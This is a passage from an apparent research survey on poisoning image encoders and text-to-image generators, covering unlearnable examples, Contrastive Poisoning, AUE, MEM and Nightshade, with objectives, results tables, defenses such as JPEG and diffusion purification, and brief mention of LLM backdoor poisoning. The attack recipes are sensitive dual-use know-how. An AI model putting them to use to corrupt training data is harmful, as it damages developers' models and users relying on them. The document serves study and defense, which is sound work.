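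Checking every image also takes extra computation. The Platonic Defense roughly triples the encoding work when it uses two reference encoders about the size of the suspect one, and it must also run its own network. Repair takes more computation, since a 10-step version ran that network 36 times per image and the default uses 20 steps. DEFUSE needs about 20 steps of Stable Diffusion XL for each image, which could be acceptable for screening a dataset once but a heavy load for a busy service.

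A user who trusts DINOv2 enough to check another encoder against it could use DINOv2 instead. The checks are more useful when replacing the suspect encoder would take a lot of work, for instance because a search engine has already stored millions of embeddings from it, or when the encoder handles specialized images better than general-purpose encoders do.

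## Can poisoning make contrastive training useless?

Availability poisoning adds faint noise to training images so that the encoder learns poor features, with no trigger and no chosen target. A saboteur could use it to spoil a competitor's dataset, but most researchers intend it for people who want to publish images without letting others train on them, much as artists use Glaze and Nightshade against image generators. These researchers call the altered images unlearnable examples. *To See is Not to Learn* (2026) reports that a model trained on such images fits them well but does badly on clean ones. The noise can do severe damage when every training image carries it, but the damage shrinks quickly as clean images are added to the dataset.

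### Why noise that ruins a classifier spares SimCLR

One common recipe, error minimization, makes the images too easy to learn from. The publisher trains a stand-in classifier $f$ and adjusts the noise $\delta$ on each image, both to reduce the same loss:

$$\min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\right]$$

The limit $\epsilon$ is usually 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel, or about 3% of the range. Suppose the noise gives all airplanes one faint texture and all dogs another. A classifier can predict the label from the texture, so its loss falls almost to zero before it has learned what an airplane looks like. Test images lack the texture, so the classifier fails on them. A second method, adversarial poisoning, alters each image until a classifier trained on clean images misclassifies it.

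Both recipes work on supervised training but mostly fail on contrastive training, as He, Zha and Katabi (2022) found in *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*. They altered every image in CIFAR-10 and trained ResNet-18 models. Supervised accuracy fell to 19.9% with error minimization and 8.7% with adversarial poisoning, compared with 10% for random guessing. They then trained encoders on the same altered images with SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL, and used clean images to train a linear classifier on top of each encoder. Accuracy was 91% to 92% with error minimization, about the same as when the encoders were trained on clean images, and 79% to 82% with adversarial poisoning.

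The noise in both recipes clusters by category, but contrastive training doesn't predict categories. SimCLR and MoCo have to match two views of one airplane and distinguish them from other images, including other airplanes. A texture that all airplanes share doesn't help tell one airplane from another, so the encoder still has to learn from the airplane itself.

### Making two views too easy to match

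He and colleagues' own attack, Contrastive Poisoning, gives the encoder a shortcut for the task it really performs. It applies error minimization to the contrastive loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{\|\delta(x)\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{CL}}\big(f_\theta;\{x_i+\delta(x_i)\}\big)\right]$$

The attacker updates the encoder $f_\theta$ for several steps with the noise fixed, then updates the noise with the encoder fixed, and repeats. The victim later trains a new encoder on the poisoned images.

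The noise must survive augmentation, because the encoder only ever sees cropped and recolored views. If the two views are $v_1=t_1(x+\delta)$ and $v_2=t_2(x+\delta)$, the chain rule gives the gradient for the noise:

$$\nabla_\delta L=J_1^{\top}\nabla_{v_1}L+J_2^{\top}\nabla_{v_2}L$$

Here $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the derivatives of the two views with respect to the original pixels. For a brightness change that multiplies every pixel by 1.2, $J$ is 1.2 times the identity. Cropping, resizing and the color changes are all differentiable, so the attacker can optimize the noise through them.

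Ordinary MoCo and BYOL training drops one of the two terms because no gradient passes through the slowly updated second encoder, but Contrastive Poisoning keeps both. With noise made for each image separately, keeping both terms lowered the victim's accuracy from 74.8% to 55.1% for MoCo and from 79.9% to 59.6% for BYOL.

The attacker can make separate noise for each image (sample-wise) or one noise pattern for each category (class-wise). The table shows linear-probe accuracy when every training image has added noise of at most 8/255 and the attacker knows the victim's training method.

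| Dataset | Method | Clean | Random noise | Sample-wise | Class-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 91.8% | 90.4% | 44.9% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | MoCo v2 | 91.8% | 90.1% | 55.1% | 61.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 92.2% | 90.7% | 59.6% | 56.9% |
| ImageNet-100 | SimCLR | 69.3% | 67.5% | 48.2% | 55.6% |

These encoders are much worse but not useless. On ImageNet-100, the poisoned encoder still reached 48.2% accuracy, while guessing would give 1%. The damage carried over to other tasks. Poisoning lowered the ImageNet-100 encoder's accuracy on STL-10 from 82.0% to 67.8%, even with a clean linear classifier.

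Sample-wise noise usually does more harm, but it is closely fitted to one training method. Noise made with SimCLR left MoCo at 82.0% accuracy and BYOL at 85.4%. Class-wise noise made with BYOL held all three methods to between 57% and 62% and cut supervised accuracy to about 10%, but the attacker needs labels to make it. Liu, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*, add that a developer can average the images in a category to reveal the shared pattern and then remove it.

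To see what the encoder had learned, He and colleagues split the contrastive loss into two parts. Alignment measures how close the embeddings of two views of one image are, and uniformity measures how widely the embeddings of different images spread out. The noise mostly affected alignment. Two views of a poisoned image had almost identical embeddings, while the embeddings of two views of a clean image could be as far apart as unrelated vectors. The encoder had learned to match the noise, so it could align two views of a poisoned image without learning much about which features belong together, such as a dog's head and its legs.

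### Ruining supervised and contrastive training together

A company that collects images can try several training methods and keep the best model, so a publisher needs noise that works against all of them. Sample-wise Contrastive Poisoning made with SimCLR hardly affects supervised training. To address this, *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2022) adds a term that makes the noise separable by category. Transferable Poisoning, by Liu, Backes and Zhang, alternates between two kinds of update on a shared network, one using labels and the other using the alignment and uniformity losses.

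Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024), in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, found a simpler way. When they trained an ordinary classifier with SimCLR's strong cropping and color changes, its contrastive loss fell along with its supervised loss. They therefore kept the two supervised recipes and added these augmentations, written $\pi$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}\left[L_{\text{SL}}\big(f(\pi(x+\delta)),y\big)\right]$$

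This is their AUE attack. The matching version of adversarial poisoning, AAP, alters each image until a classifier trained with the same augmentations assigns it to the next category on the list. The table shows their accuracy figures for CIFAR-10 and the time needed to make the noise on one GPU.

| Noise | Supervised | SimCLR | MoCo | BYOL | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 91.3% | 91.5% | 92.3% | |
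| Contrastive Poisoning, made with SimCLR | 94.5% | 38.7% | 69.3% | 79.5% | 48 |
| *Transferable Unlearnable Examples*, made with MoCo | 10.1% | 57.2% | 51.6% | 60.1% | 8.5 |
| Transferable Poisoning | 14.8% | 31.4% | 54.1% | 61.8% | 16 |
| AUE | 18.9% | 52.4% | 57.0% | 58.2% | 2.7 |
| AAP | 9.2% | 39.1% | 40.4% | 43.3% | 2.2 |

AUE and AAP save time by avoiding the large batches and long training that contrastive losses require. AUE also did much better on larger images. On ImageNet-100, it took about 12 hours on one GPU. It cut accuracy from 77.8% to 5.1% for supervised training, and from 62–66% to at most 7.5% for four contrastive methods.

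Studies rank the attacks differently. Liu and colleagues compared the highest accuracy a victim could reach with any of six methods on CIFAR-10, and got 41.7% for Transferable Poisoning, 48.6% for AAP and 64.8% for AUE. The studies differ most for AUE on CIFAR-100, where Wang and colleagues report that no method exceeded 19.2%, but Liu and colleagues reached 63.2%, close to their accuracy with clean images. AUE is sensitive to the strength of the augmentations used to make the noise, which could explain the difference, but neither paper establishes this.

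### Is it the encoder that fails, or the classifier?

Wang and colleagues trained the final linear classifier on altered images, while He and colleagues trained it on clean ones. This choice greatly affects the measured accuracy, which for SimCLR with adversarial poisoning was 48.4% in the first study and 81.5% in the second.

Poisoned and clean images can end up in different parts of embedding space. A classifier trained only on the poisoned ones then fails on clean test images, even if the encoder still separates clean dogs from clean airplanes. When Wang and colleagues switched to clean images for this last step, AUE and AAP did less damage, while Contrastive Poisoning did about as much as before. (The choice of classifier data can't explain everything, because Liu and colleagues measured 75% for adversarial poisoning although their victim had only altered images.)

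AUE's 7.5% on ImageNet-100 therefore applies to a developer who has no clean labeled images. Wang and colleagues consider this realistic when the publisher alters everything before release. But people who download an encoder usually train a classifier on their own photographs, so He and colleagues' test is more relevant to them.

### Adding noise to captioned images

CLIP-style training is harder to poison in this way, because captions don't fall into a few categories that could each have their own texture. In *Multimodal Unlearnable Examples*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024) tried error minimization on images alone, then designed MEM, which also adds three or five words to the start of each caption. While making the noise, they shuffle the captions among the images but keep each image's added words with it. This makes the noise match those words instead of the caption's meaning.

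CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder were trained from scratch for 32 epochs on Flickr30k. With clean data, the median rank of a correct caption for a new image was 12. With image noise alone, the median rank was 197, and with five extra words it was 445. A random order would give 711.

The extra words are easy to notice. One caption begins "The baked instaa" and then describes a bride. More natural wording, such as "I was like," weakened the three-word version only slightly, lowering the median rank from 412 to 365. A developer who replaces all captions with machine-written ones, as several current pipelines do, would remove both kinds of wording.

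Making this noise also requires access to the pictures, which is a problem if people must send private photographs to a service to protect them. *T2UE* (2025) generates the noise from a written description, so the owner doesn't have to share the image. Qu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Generate Cross-Task Unexploitable Examples* that the method depends on a good description.

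A collector might use a photograph to train an object detector or a scene classifier instead of an encoder, and noise made for one task often fails on another. Qu and colleagues address this gap by training a network that produces noise for any image in one pass. Each training step updates the network for one task, such as segmentation, and checks the result on a different task, which favors noise that works on both.

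Altering every training image in COCO cut an object detector's average precision from 48.7 to 3.9. Accuracy on scene recognition, which the network had never trained on, fell from 71.0% to 45.2% when the network had trained only on segmentation tasks, and to 33.0% when it had trained on a wider mix. UnSeg, an earlier method, lowered accuracy to 68.9% and 61.9%, respectively, when trained on the same tasks.

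### What happens when some images are clean?

In all the results so far, every image in the dataset carries noise. The next table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy when some images are clean. The second column gives SimCLR's accuracy when the developer throws the altered images away. The first three columns of results come from He and colleagues and the last two from Wang and colleagues.

| Share altered | SimCLR, clean images only | SimCLR, sample-wise Contrastive Poisoning | SimCLR, class-wise Contrastive Poisoning | SimCLR, AUE | Supervised, AUE |
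|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | | 44.9% | 68.0% | 52.4% | 18.9% |
| 95% | | | | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| 90% | 70.6% | 59.1% | 76.5% | 74.5% | 82.2% |
| 80% | 78.6% | 72.2% | 80.7% | 79.7% | 87.6% |
| 50% | 85.2% | 83.7% | 86.4% | | |
| 20% | 87.9% | 88.1% | 89.5% | | |
| 5% | 89.5% | 89.6% | 89.8% | | |

Supervised training recovers fastest. With 2,500 clean images among 47,500 altered ones, its accuracy rises from 18.9% to 75.6%, because the texture no longer predicts every label. Sample-wise Contrastive Poisoning loses the least of its effect when clean images are mixed in. When 90% of the images are altered, a developer who kept the altered ones would do 11.5 points worse than one who discarded them, so the noise harms training. At 50%, the difference is only 1.5 points, and at 20% it disappears. With class-wise noise, the developer always gains a little by keeping the altered images.

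Unlike availability poisoning, an attack on CLIP with false captions can succeed with a few hundred bad pairs among millions of clean ones. It only has to make the model learn one association that the clean data doesn't contradict. Availability poisoning has to stop the encoder from learning general features, but the encoder can still learn them from the clean images.

### Can a developer wash the noise out?

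Even when every image carries noise, fairly simple processing removes most of its effect. JPEG compression discards fine detail, including much of the noise. In Wang and colleagues' tests, compression raised supervised accuracy from 18.9% to 84.9% against AUE and from 9.2% to 84.3% against AAP. In Liu and colleagues' tests, compression reduced accuracy on clean images to 85.2%, so most of the remaining loss probably comes from the compression, not the poison.

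Adversarial training adds the most damaging noise it can find to each training image, so the model learns not to rely on such faint patterns. Purification uses a diffusion model to redraw each image without the poisoning noise. He and colleagues also tested matrix completion, which deletes a quarter of the pixels at random and fills them in from the image's overall structure. The table shows SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

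| Treatment | AUE | AAP | Sample-wise Contrastive Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 39.1% | 44.9% |
| Light blurring | 69.1% | 76.7% | 47.8% |
| Adversarial training | 80.9% | 78.4% | 79.3% |
| Diffusion purification | 83.1% | 80.8% | |
| Matrix completion | | | 85.6% |
| Clean images, no treatment | 91.3% | 91.3% | 91.8% |

Adversarial training takes much longer than ordinary training and limits accuracy. Liu and colleagues reached only 81.2% with it on clean images, so although it removed nearly all the harm AUE could do, it lowered accuracy by ten points itself.

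The blurring result may matter most in practice, because blurring is a standard part of SimCLR on larger images. Wang and colleagues list cropping, flipping, color changes and grayscale as their contrastive augmentations, but not blurring, and they used similar augmentations for ImageNet-100. AUE's very low accuracy figures on that dataset might not hold if training included blurring.

*Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (2023) reports that purifying images with a diffusion model restored both supervised and unsupervised training, even when the diffusion model had learned from a different distribution than the images. Publishers are also at a disadvantage because the noise is fixed once an image is online, and a collector can wait for a better way to remove it.

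### One person's photographs in a web-scale dataset

A thousand altered photographs are a negligible share of a dataset the size of LAION-5B. On CIFAR-10, altering 5% of the images did no more harm than removing them, so one person could not realistically damage a web-scale encoder this way.

Some people only want to keep their own pictures from being learned, a more modest aim that overall accuracy doesn't measure. Their altered photographs may contribute little to training, but the encoder will learn what faces look like from other people's photographs, and the noise isn't designed to fool an encoder that already knows this. The noise is also harder for an individual to make, because many methods optimize it over a whole dataset. Li, Cai and colleagues note in *Versatile Transferable Unlearnable Example Generator* that such noise works much less well on images outside that dataset.

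The link between a face and a name is a better candidate for protection. If every captioned photograph of a person carries noise, 100% of the examples for that name are altered, however large the dataset is. The MEM study came closest to testing this. The researchers gave 200 public figures new names, altered every training photograph of them, and fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP models on those photographs for ten epochs. The table shows how often a search on new photographs returned the right match in the top ten results.

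| Image encoder | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on clean photographs | Fine-tuned on altered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.6% | 80.7% | 6.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 3.3% | 85.3% | 6.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | 3.0% | 94.0% | 93.3% |

The protection worked on two models and failed completely on the third, ViT-B/32. The researchers had made the noise with a ResNet-50, and they suggest that it failed because ViT-B/32 has a different architecture and starting weights. A person posting photographs can't know which model a stranger will use. The test also included no clean photographs of the same people, but in practice friends and newspapers post pictures that the person doesn't control.

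Pretrained models are a broader problem for these methods, and are the subject of *When Priors Backfire* (2026). *A3* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing methods assume the collector trains from scratch or on many altered images. It studies prompt learning, which adapts a pretrained model such as CLIP from a few examples. On images with error-minimizing noise, its countermeasure, also called A3, scored an average of 82.4% over seven datasets, compared with 65.5% for an existing prompt-learning method. *The Pen is Mightier than the Pixel* (2026) suggests that large vision-language models such as LLaVA may also resist the existing noise, because they are larger and more extensively trained.

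He and colleagues think poisoning best suits an organization that owns nearly all the data of its kind, such as a hospital releasing pathology slides or a weather service releasing satellite images. Such an organization can alter every image before release, which no individual on the open web can do. But a collector might still weaken the poison by compressing or purifying the images before training on them.

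## Why can about a hundred images change what a generator draws?

The number of poisoned pictures needed to change what a generator draws for one word depends mainly on how many clean pictures of the same thing are in the training data, and even a huge dataset contains relatively few. Nightshade, an attack that Shan and colleagues introduced in 2023, used fewer than 100 altered pictures to change what Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) drew for a chosen word. SDXL had already finished its main training and was learning from a much smaller set of new pictures, so the result doesn't show that 100 would be enough in a full web-scale dataset.

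### How many pictures stand behind one word?

Shan and colleagues measured concept sparsity in LAION-Aesthetic in two ways. The simpler measure is word frequency, the share of captions that contain a given word. For more than 92% of concepts, this share is below 0.04%, or 240,000 of the 600 million pairs. "Dragon" is slightly above that level, at 0.049%, or about 294,000 pairs.

Word frequency leaves out pictures captioned with related words, which also affect what the model draws. A picture captioned "a fire-breathing wyvern" affects what it draws for "dragon" because the text encoder gives the two words similar embeddings. Semantic frequency includes these related captions. Shan and colleagues compared words by their embeddings in CLIP's text encoder and treated two concepts as related if the distance between them was below 4.8. Ding, Li and colleagues (2024), from the same University of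 Chicago laboratory, report in a follow-up paper, *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, that this threshold comes from measurements on synonyms. Counting related captions roughly doubles the figure for "dragon," to 0.104%, or 624,000 pairs.

Other researchers have also found that a few concepts are very common and most are rare. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) shows this pattern for ImageNet's 1,000 categories in two LAION datasets. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) reports it for several training sets and finds that a concept's frequency in one set is a good guide to its frequency in another. An attacker could probably use a public dataset to identify which concepts are rare in a private one.

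Caption counts also overstate how much clean data there is. For people and art styles, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) found in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* that the concept appeared in only about 60% of the images whose captions named it. For example, some pictures with captions that mention Mary Lee Pfeiffer, Tom Cruise's mother, don't show her. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* reports that 5% to 36% of pairs have mismatched concepts, depending on the dataset. An attacker, by contrast, can make every poisoned pair support the same false association.

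### Putting dog captions on cat pictures

The simplest attack uses dirty-label poison. The attacker pairs pictures of cats with captions about dogs, so the generator learns to draw a cat when a prompt contains "dog."

Shan and colleagues tested this on a latent diffusion model that they trained from scratch on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions. The attack succeeded 77% of the time with 500 poisoned pairs (0.05%) and 92% with 1,000 (0.1%). They used a CLIP classifier to determine whether each generated picture showed the original concept or the attacker's substitute.

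The attack also works on newer generators, at least in fine-tuning. In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three already trained models on 12,500 image-caption pairs, including 125 poisoned pairs for each of 25 concepts. They tried ordinary dirty-label poison as well as pictures altered faintly to make a captioning model describe them wrongly. Both methods pair a picture with a false caption. The table shows the success rates on a collection of high-resolution photographs.

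| Generator | Released | Ordinary picture, false caption | Altered picture, false caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | December 2022 | 85% | 95% |
| SDXL | June 2023 | 93% | 94% |
| FLUX | August 2024 | 100% | 99% |

FLUX uses a transformer instead of the older models' convolutional denoising network, so the attack doesn't depend on the older design. Results for Stable Diffusion 2.1 were similar with other captioning models and with pictures from LAION-Aesthetic, where ordinary false captions succeeded 83% to 88% of the time.

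These rates are hard to compare with Shan and colleagues' figures because Wu and colleagues used an easier test of success. They used a CLIP classifier to assign each picture to one of 100 concepts, and counted the attack as successful whenever that wasn't the requested concept. Even with a clean Stable Diffusion 2.1 model, 9% of pictures met this test, and a picture of nothing recognizable probably would too.

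The fine-tuning sets also contained far more poison than a developer is likely to collect by accident. The 25 attacks together made up a quarter of each set. If the remaining 9,375 clean pairs covered the 100 most common concepts evenly, each concept would have about 94 clean pairs, fewer than the 125 poisoned pairs in each attack. Fine-tuning on a small, badly contaminated set is a real risk, but an attack's success on such a set is weak evidence that it would work on a larger one.

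Wu and colleagues also varied the number of altered pictures per concept while fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1:

| Poisoned pictures per concept | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 9% | 58% | 82% | 87% | 89% | 95% |

The first 25 pictures raised the success rate by 49 points, while the last 25 raised it by only 6. An attacker who gets a few dozen pictures into a small fine-tuning set can therefore do considerable damage.

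A developer can undo ordinary false captions by recaptioning the data, because the captioning model will usually describe the cat as a cat, and the pair becomes a normal training example. To avoid this, the attacker needs pictures that match their captions.

### How a dog picture can teach "cat"

Nightshade makes clean-label poison. Each picture shows a dog and has a caption about a dog, but its features are close to those of a cat. Latent diffusion makes this possible because the denoising network learns from a compressed version of each picture, $z$, not the original pixels. If a small change to the pixels moves $z$ toward that of a cat, a person still sees a dog, but the generator trains on something closer to a cat.

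The attacker starts with a collection of ordinary dog pictures and their captions, and chooses the captions most strongly tied to the concept. With $E$ as the text encoder, each caption $y$ gets the score

$$\mathrm{sim}\big(E(y),E(\text{"dog"})\big)$$

Shan and colleagues keep only the 5,000 captions with the highest scores, because a caption such as "a dog tied up outside a bakery with a striped awning" would direct some of the poison's effect at bakeries and awnings instead of dogs. They then draw the poisoned samples from these captions at random, which makes it harder for a defender to reconstruct the exact selection.

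Next, the attacker asks an image generator for "a photo of a cat" many times. The resulting pictures are called anchors. Generated pictures tend to show a typical cat in plain view, so they all push the model toward similar features. Photographs from the web would vary more, with cats in odd positions or half hidden behind furniture.

Finally, the attacker pairs each dog picture $x$ with an anchor $x_a$ and looks for a small change $\delta$ to the dog picture that solves

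$$\min_{\delta}\ \|F(x+\delta)-F(x_a)\|^2\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathrm{LPIPS}(x+\delta,x)<p$$

$F$ is the image encoder of a generator that the attacker can run. LPIPS compares two pictures' features in a neural network to estimate how different the pictures look to a person. The limit $p$ keeps the altered picture close to the original. Limiting LPIPS allows larger changes in busy areas such as fur, where people are less likely to notice them, than in a clear sky. The attacker publishes $x+\delta$ with the original caption.

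The attacker doesn't have to control the caption, because it is correct. Ding and colleagues note that clean-label and dirty-label poison give the generator the same kind of false pair, a "dog" text embedding with cat-like image features. Most captioning models should still describe the altered picture as a dog, since they use different image encoders. However, software can find the changes. The University of Cambridge reports that a tool called LightShed detected Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy.

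### Why a few poisoned pictures outweigh thousands of clean ones

Shan and colleagues found that 50 poisoned pictures could have a considerable effect on a concept, even though the targeted concepts had an average of 2,260 related clean samples. They attribute this to the variety among clean pictures. Dogs, for example, come in many breeds, poses and surroundings, so clean samples move the model's weights in many different directions, while Nightshade's samples all move them in nearly the same direction.

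A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose every training picture moves the weights by one unit. If $n$ clean pictures move them in unrelated directions, most of the movement cancels, and the total is about $\sqrt{n}$. If $K$ poisoned pictures all move them in the same direction, the total is $K$. With 2,260 clean pictures and 50 poisoned ones,

$$\sqrt{2260}\approx 48\qquad\text{and}\qquad K=50$$

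The two groups then have about the same effect. With 200 poisoned pictures, the poison has about four times the effect of the clean data.

Clean dog pictures have a lot in common, so treating their effects as unrelated is only reasonable for a model that already draws dogs well. Such a model has mostly learned what dogs share, and most of its remaining errors are specific to each picture. But the poisoned pictures contradict what it has learned, so each one produces a large error. As the model starts to draw cats, the real dog pictures all pull it back toward dogs, and their effects no longer cancel out. The calculation explains the start of the attack better than its final result.

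Wu and colleagues found some evidence that the size of the error matters. Stable Diffusion 2.1 had a higher loss on their altered pictures than on ordinary pictures with the same kind of false caption, and the altered pictures tended to be more effective as poison. The researchers suggest that the higher loss leads to larger updates, but they did not test this separately.

Consistency doesn't fully explain the high success rates. If a diffusion model learned its training data perfectly, it would draw each subject as often as that subject appeared with the caption. With 50 cat images and 2,260 dog images under the same caption, it would draw a cat about 2% of the time, far below the 70% to 80% that Nightshade achieved.

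The choice of captions may account for part of the gap. People usually test the model with a short prompt such as "a photo of a dog," and Nightshade's captions are unusually close to such prompts. If only 20 (a hypothetical number) of the 2,260 clean captions were equally close, the 50 poison pairs would make up 71% of the 70 most relevant pairs. Training also stops long before a model has learned its data perfectly, so a strong effect early in training can last.

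### What happened in four generators

Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on four models. They trained one from scratch on Conceptual Captions, as in the dirty-label test. The other three, Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd, were already pretrained, and the researchers trained them further on 100,000 new pairs. They evaluated the generated pictures with the CLIP classifier and also asked people how well the pictures matched the prompts.

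Nightshade succeeded 70% to 80% of the time with 50 poisoned samples for a concept, and more than 84% of the time with 200. The dirty-label attack, which uses false captions, needed 500 samples to reach 77% on the model trained from scratch, so Nightshade's samples seem to be around ten times as effective. Clean-label poison is usually weaker than false captions because the attacker can make only small changes to the picture, but Nightshade's careful selection of captions and anchors evidently more than made up for this.

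Ding and colleagues used the same method to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 20,000 pairs, 200 of them (1%) poisoned, and looked at where in the model the change occurs. They kept the image and text encoders fixed, as developers normally do, so only the denoising network could learn the false association. They then made cross-attention maps, which show the parts of a generated picture that the network connects with a particular word.

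In a clean model, the map for "bird" showed the outline of a bird. When the poison linked "bird" to chandeliers, the model drew a chandelier and the map showed its outline. The word therefore still determined what the network drew, but the network had learned the wrong appearance for it. In a third model, where the poison linked "fish" to bicycles, "bird" still produced a normal bird and a normal map. These individual examples illustrate the mechanism but don't give a success rate.

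#### When the attacker uses a different model

An attacker may not know which generator will train on the pictures, so Shan and colleagues made poison with one of their four models and tested it on the others. It succeeded more than 72% of the time for every combination.

Some of these tests were easier than they sound, because the attacker's changes target the image encoder and different generators often have similar encoders. According to Ding and colleagues, all Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 models use the same image encoder. SDXL's encoder has the same architecture but newly trained weights. Poison that works on one of these models therefore has a good chance of working on another, even if their denoising networks are very different.

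That reasoning doesn't explain the attack's success on DeepFloyd, which generates pixels directly and has no such encoder. A Nightshade picture should look mostly like a dog to a model of this kind. The small pixel changes may contain patterns that any image model learns to associate with cats, but the cross-attention experiments on Stable Diffusion can't confirm this.

Wu and colleagues write that clean-label poison made for one model probably has little effect on others. This claim is hard to reconcile with the earlier result from their own laboratory, but it could still be true of a generator with a very different image encoder. If so, a developer who switches to a new encoder might escape poison that is already online, until attackers make new versions for it.

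#### Does the poison wear off?

Shan and colleagues also trained a poisoned model on another 200,000 clean samples, and the attack still succeeded 84% of the time afterwards.

Concept sparsity probably helps the poison survive. If dragons are as common in the clean data as in LAION-Aesthetic, 200,000 pairs will include only about 208 on dragons or related concepts. The model then gets little training that would correct how it draws dragons, even though the clean set is twice as large as the 100,000 pairs used for continued training. A developer who knew which word was affected could collect many more clean pictures for it, but someone would first have to notice the fault and report it.

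### Would it work in training from scratch?

In the SDXL result, the 100 poisoned pictures were mixed with 100,000 others, not with the hundreds of millions in the original training data, as is often assumed. The poison had to overwrite what SDXL had already learned, but it made up a much larger share of the data, and the clean pictures added little to what the model had already learned about the concept.

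The table compares the main experiments. The share is for one concept, with the share for all concepts in parentheses where the researchers attacked several at once.

| Source | Generator and training | Training pairs | Poisoned pairs per concept | Share | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shan and colleagues, false captions | Latent diffusion, from scratch | 1 million | 500 | 0.05% | 77% |
| Shan and colleagues, false captions | Latent diffusion, from scratch | 1 million | 1,000 | 0.1% | 92% |
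| Shan and colleagues, Nightshade | SDXL, continued training | 100,000 | 50 | 0.05% | 70–80% |
| Shan and colleagues, Nightshade | SDXL, continued training | 100,000 | 200 | 0.2% | Over 84% |
| Ding and colleagues, Nightshade | Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuning | 20,000 | 200 | 1% | Example pictures only |
| Wu and colleagues, false captions | Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and FLUX, fine-tuning | 12,500 | 125 | 1% (25%) | 85–100% |
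| Wu and colleagues, altered pictures | Stable Diffusion 1.5, from scratch | 500,000 | 500 | 0.1% (2.5%) | 97% |

Poisoning works in training from scratch, but the largest dataset in these tests had a million pairs, and LAION-Aesthetic has 600 times as many. Wu and colleagues trained only one model from scratch because doing so took ten days on a high-end GPU. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of attacks on a later stage of training, notes that dirty-label attacks on generators have mostly targeted fine-tuning.

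#### How many poisoned dragons would it take?

One way to estimate the number needed for a full dataset is to assume that the ratio of poisoned to clean samples stays the same. Shan and colleagues put the effective ratio at about 2% of the clean samples related to the concept. For an average concept in their experiments, that gives

$$0.02\times 2{,}260\approx 45$$

This is close to the 50 samples that succeeded 70% to 80% of the time. LAION-Aesthetic has many more related samples. For "dragon," the same ratio gives

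$$0.02\times 0.00104\times 600{,}000{,}000\approx 12{,}500$$

An organized group or a large online community of artists could publish 12,500 pictures, though it would be a big job for one person. The pictures would make up only 0.002% of the dataset. For a concept ten times as rare as dragons, the estimate falls to 1,250 pictures.

Nobody has tested this estimate, and there are good reasons to doubt that the ratio stays constant. Applied to 100,000 new pairs with the same share of dragons, it gives

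$$0.02\times 0.00104\times 100{,}000\approx 2$$

Two pictures would almost certainly be too few, since even 25 per concept succeeded only 58% of the time in Wu and colleagues' much smaller fine-tuning sets. The attack must need some minimum number of pictures regardless of how much clean data there is. For large datasets, 12,500 pictures could instead be far more than the attack needs.

Research on language models gives some support for a lower number. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that the number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor barely changed across models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch on amounts of text that grew with model size. But clean data should matter more for Nightshade than for a backdoor with a rare trigger. Clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so adding more of it doesn't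 weaken the backdoor, while every clean picture of a dragon weakens the false association that Nightshade is meant to create.

The study by Verma and colleagues gives a second, indirect comparison, this one from full-scale training. They asked how many pictures of a person or an art style must be in a generator's training data before it can imitate them. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.1, 1.5 and 2.1, which were trained on datasets of 2.3 billion to 5.85 billion pairs. For each of four groups of concepts, such as politicians or modern art styles, they selected 400 names ranging from rare to very common. They counted the training pictures that actually showed each one and generated 1,000 new pictures per name. Then they looked for the count at which the generated pictures began to resemble the real ones.

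Generators needed between 200 and 600 pictures of a concept to learn what it looks like, depending on the type of concept and the model. A few hundred pictures can therefore be enough even in a training set of billions. This is consistent with an attack on a rare name, where there is little clean data to overcome. Changing how a model draws a dragon is harder, because its training data includes hundreds of thousands of correct pictures of dragons.

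Verma and colleagues compared names that already had different numbers of training pictures, without adding or removing any. This works only if the names are otherwise equally easy to learn and every picture contributes equally. Nightshade's pictures are designed to contribute more than ordinary ones, so the threshold for poison could be lower than 200 for a name the model has never seen.

A direct test would require training several models that differ only in the number of poisoned pictures. Verma and colleagues estimate that finding the threshold for one concept this way could cost about $10 million. For now, 12,500 is a rough estimate for "dragon," and the true number could be several times higher or lower.

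### Who else has tested it?

Most of the direct evidence comes from one group at the University of Chicago. Shan, Ding and Wu all worked there, and some of them worked on more than one of the three papers. They varied the models, datasets and type of poison, which makes a simple mistake less likely, but they shared methods and ways of measuring success.

Other groups have found that related attacks work. Wu, Yu and colleagues showed in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* that poisoning can make harmless prompts produce unsafe pictures. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) builds on Nightshade's observation about concept sparsity and reports strong effects at low poisoning rates when the poison is tied to particular words. These results support the claim that a small amount of poison can change what a generator draws for certain prompts. They don't confirm Nightshade's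 success rates, because the attacks have different aims and use different poison.

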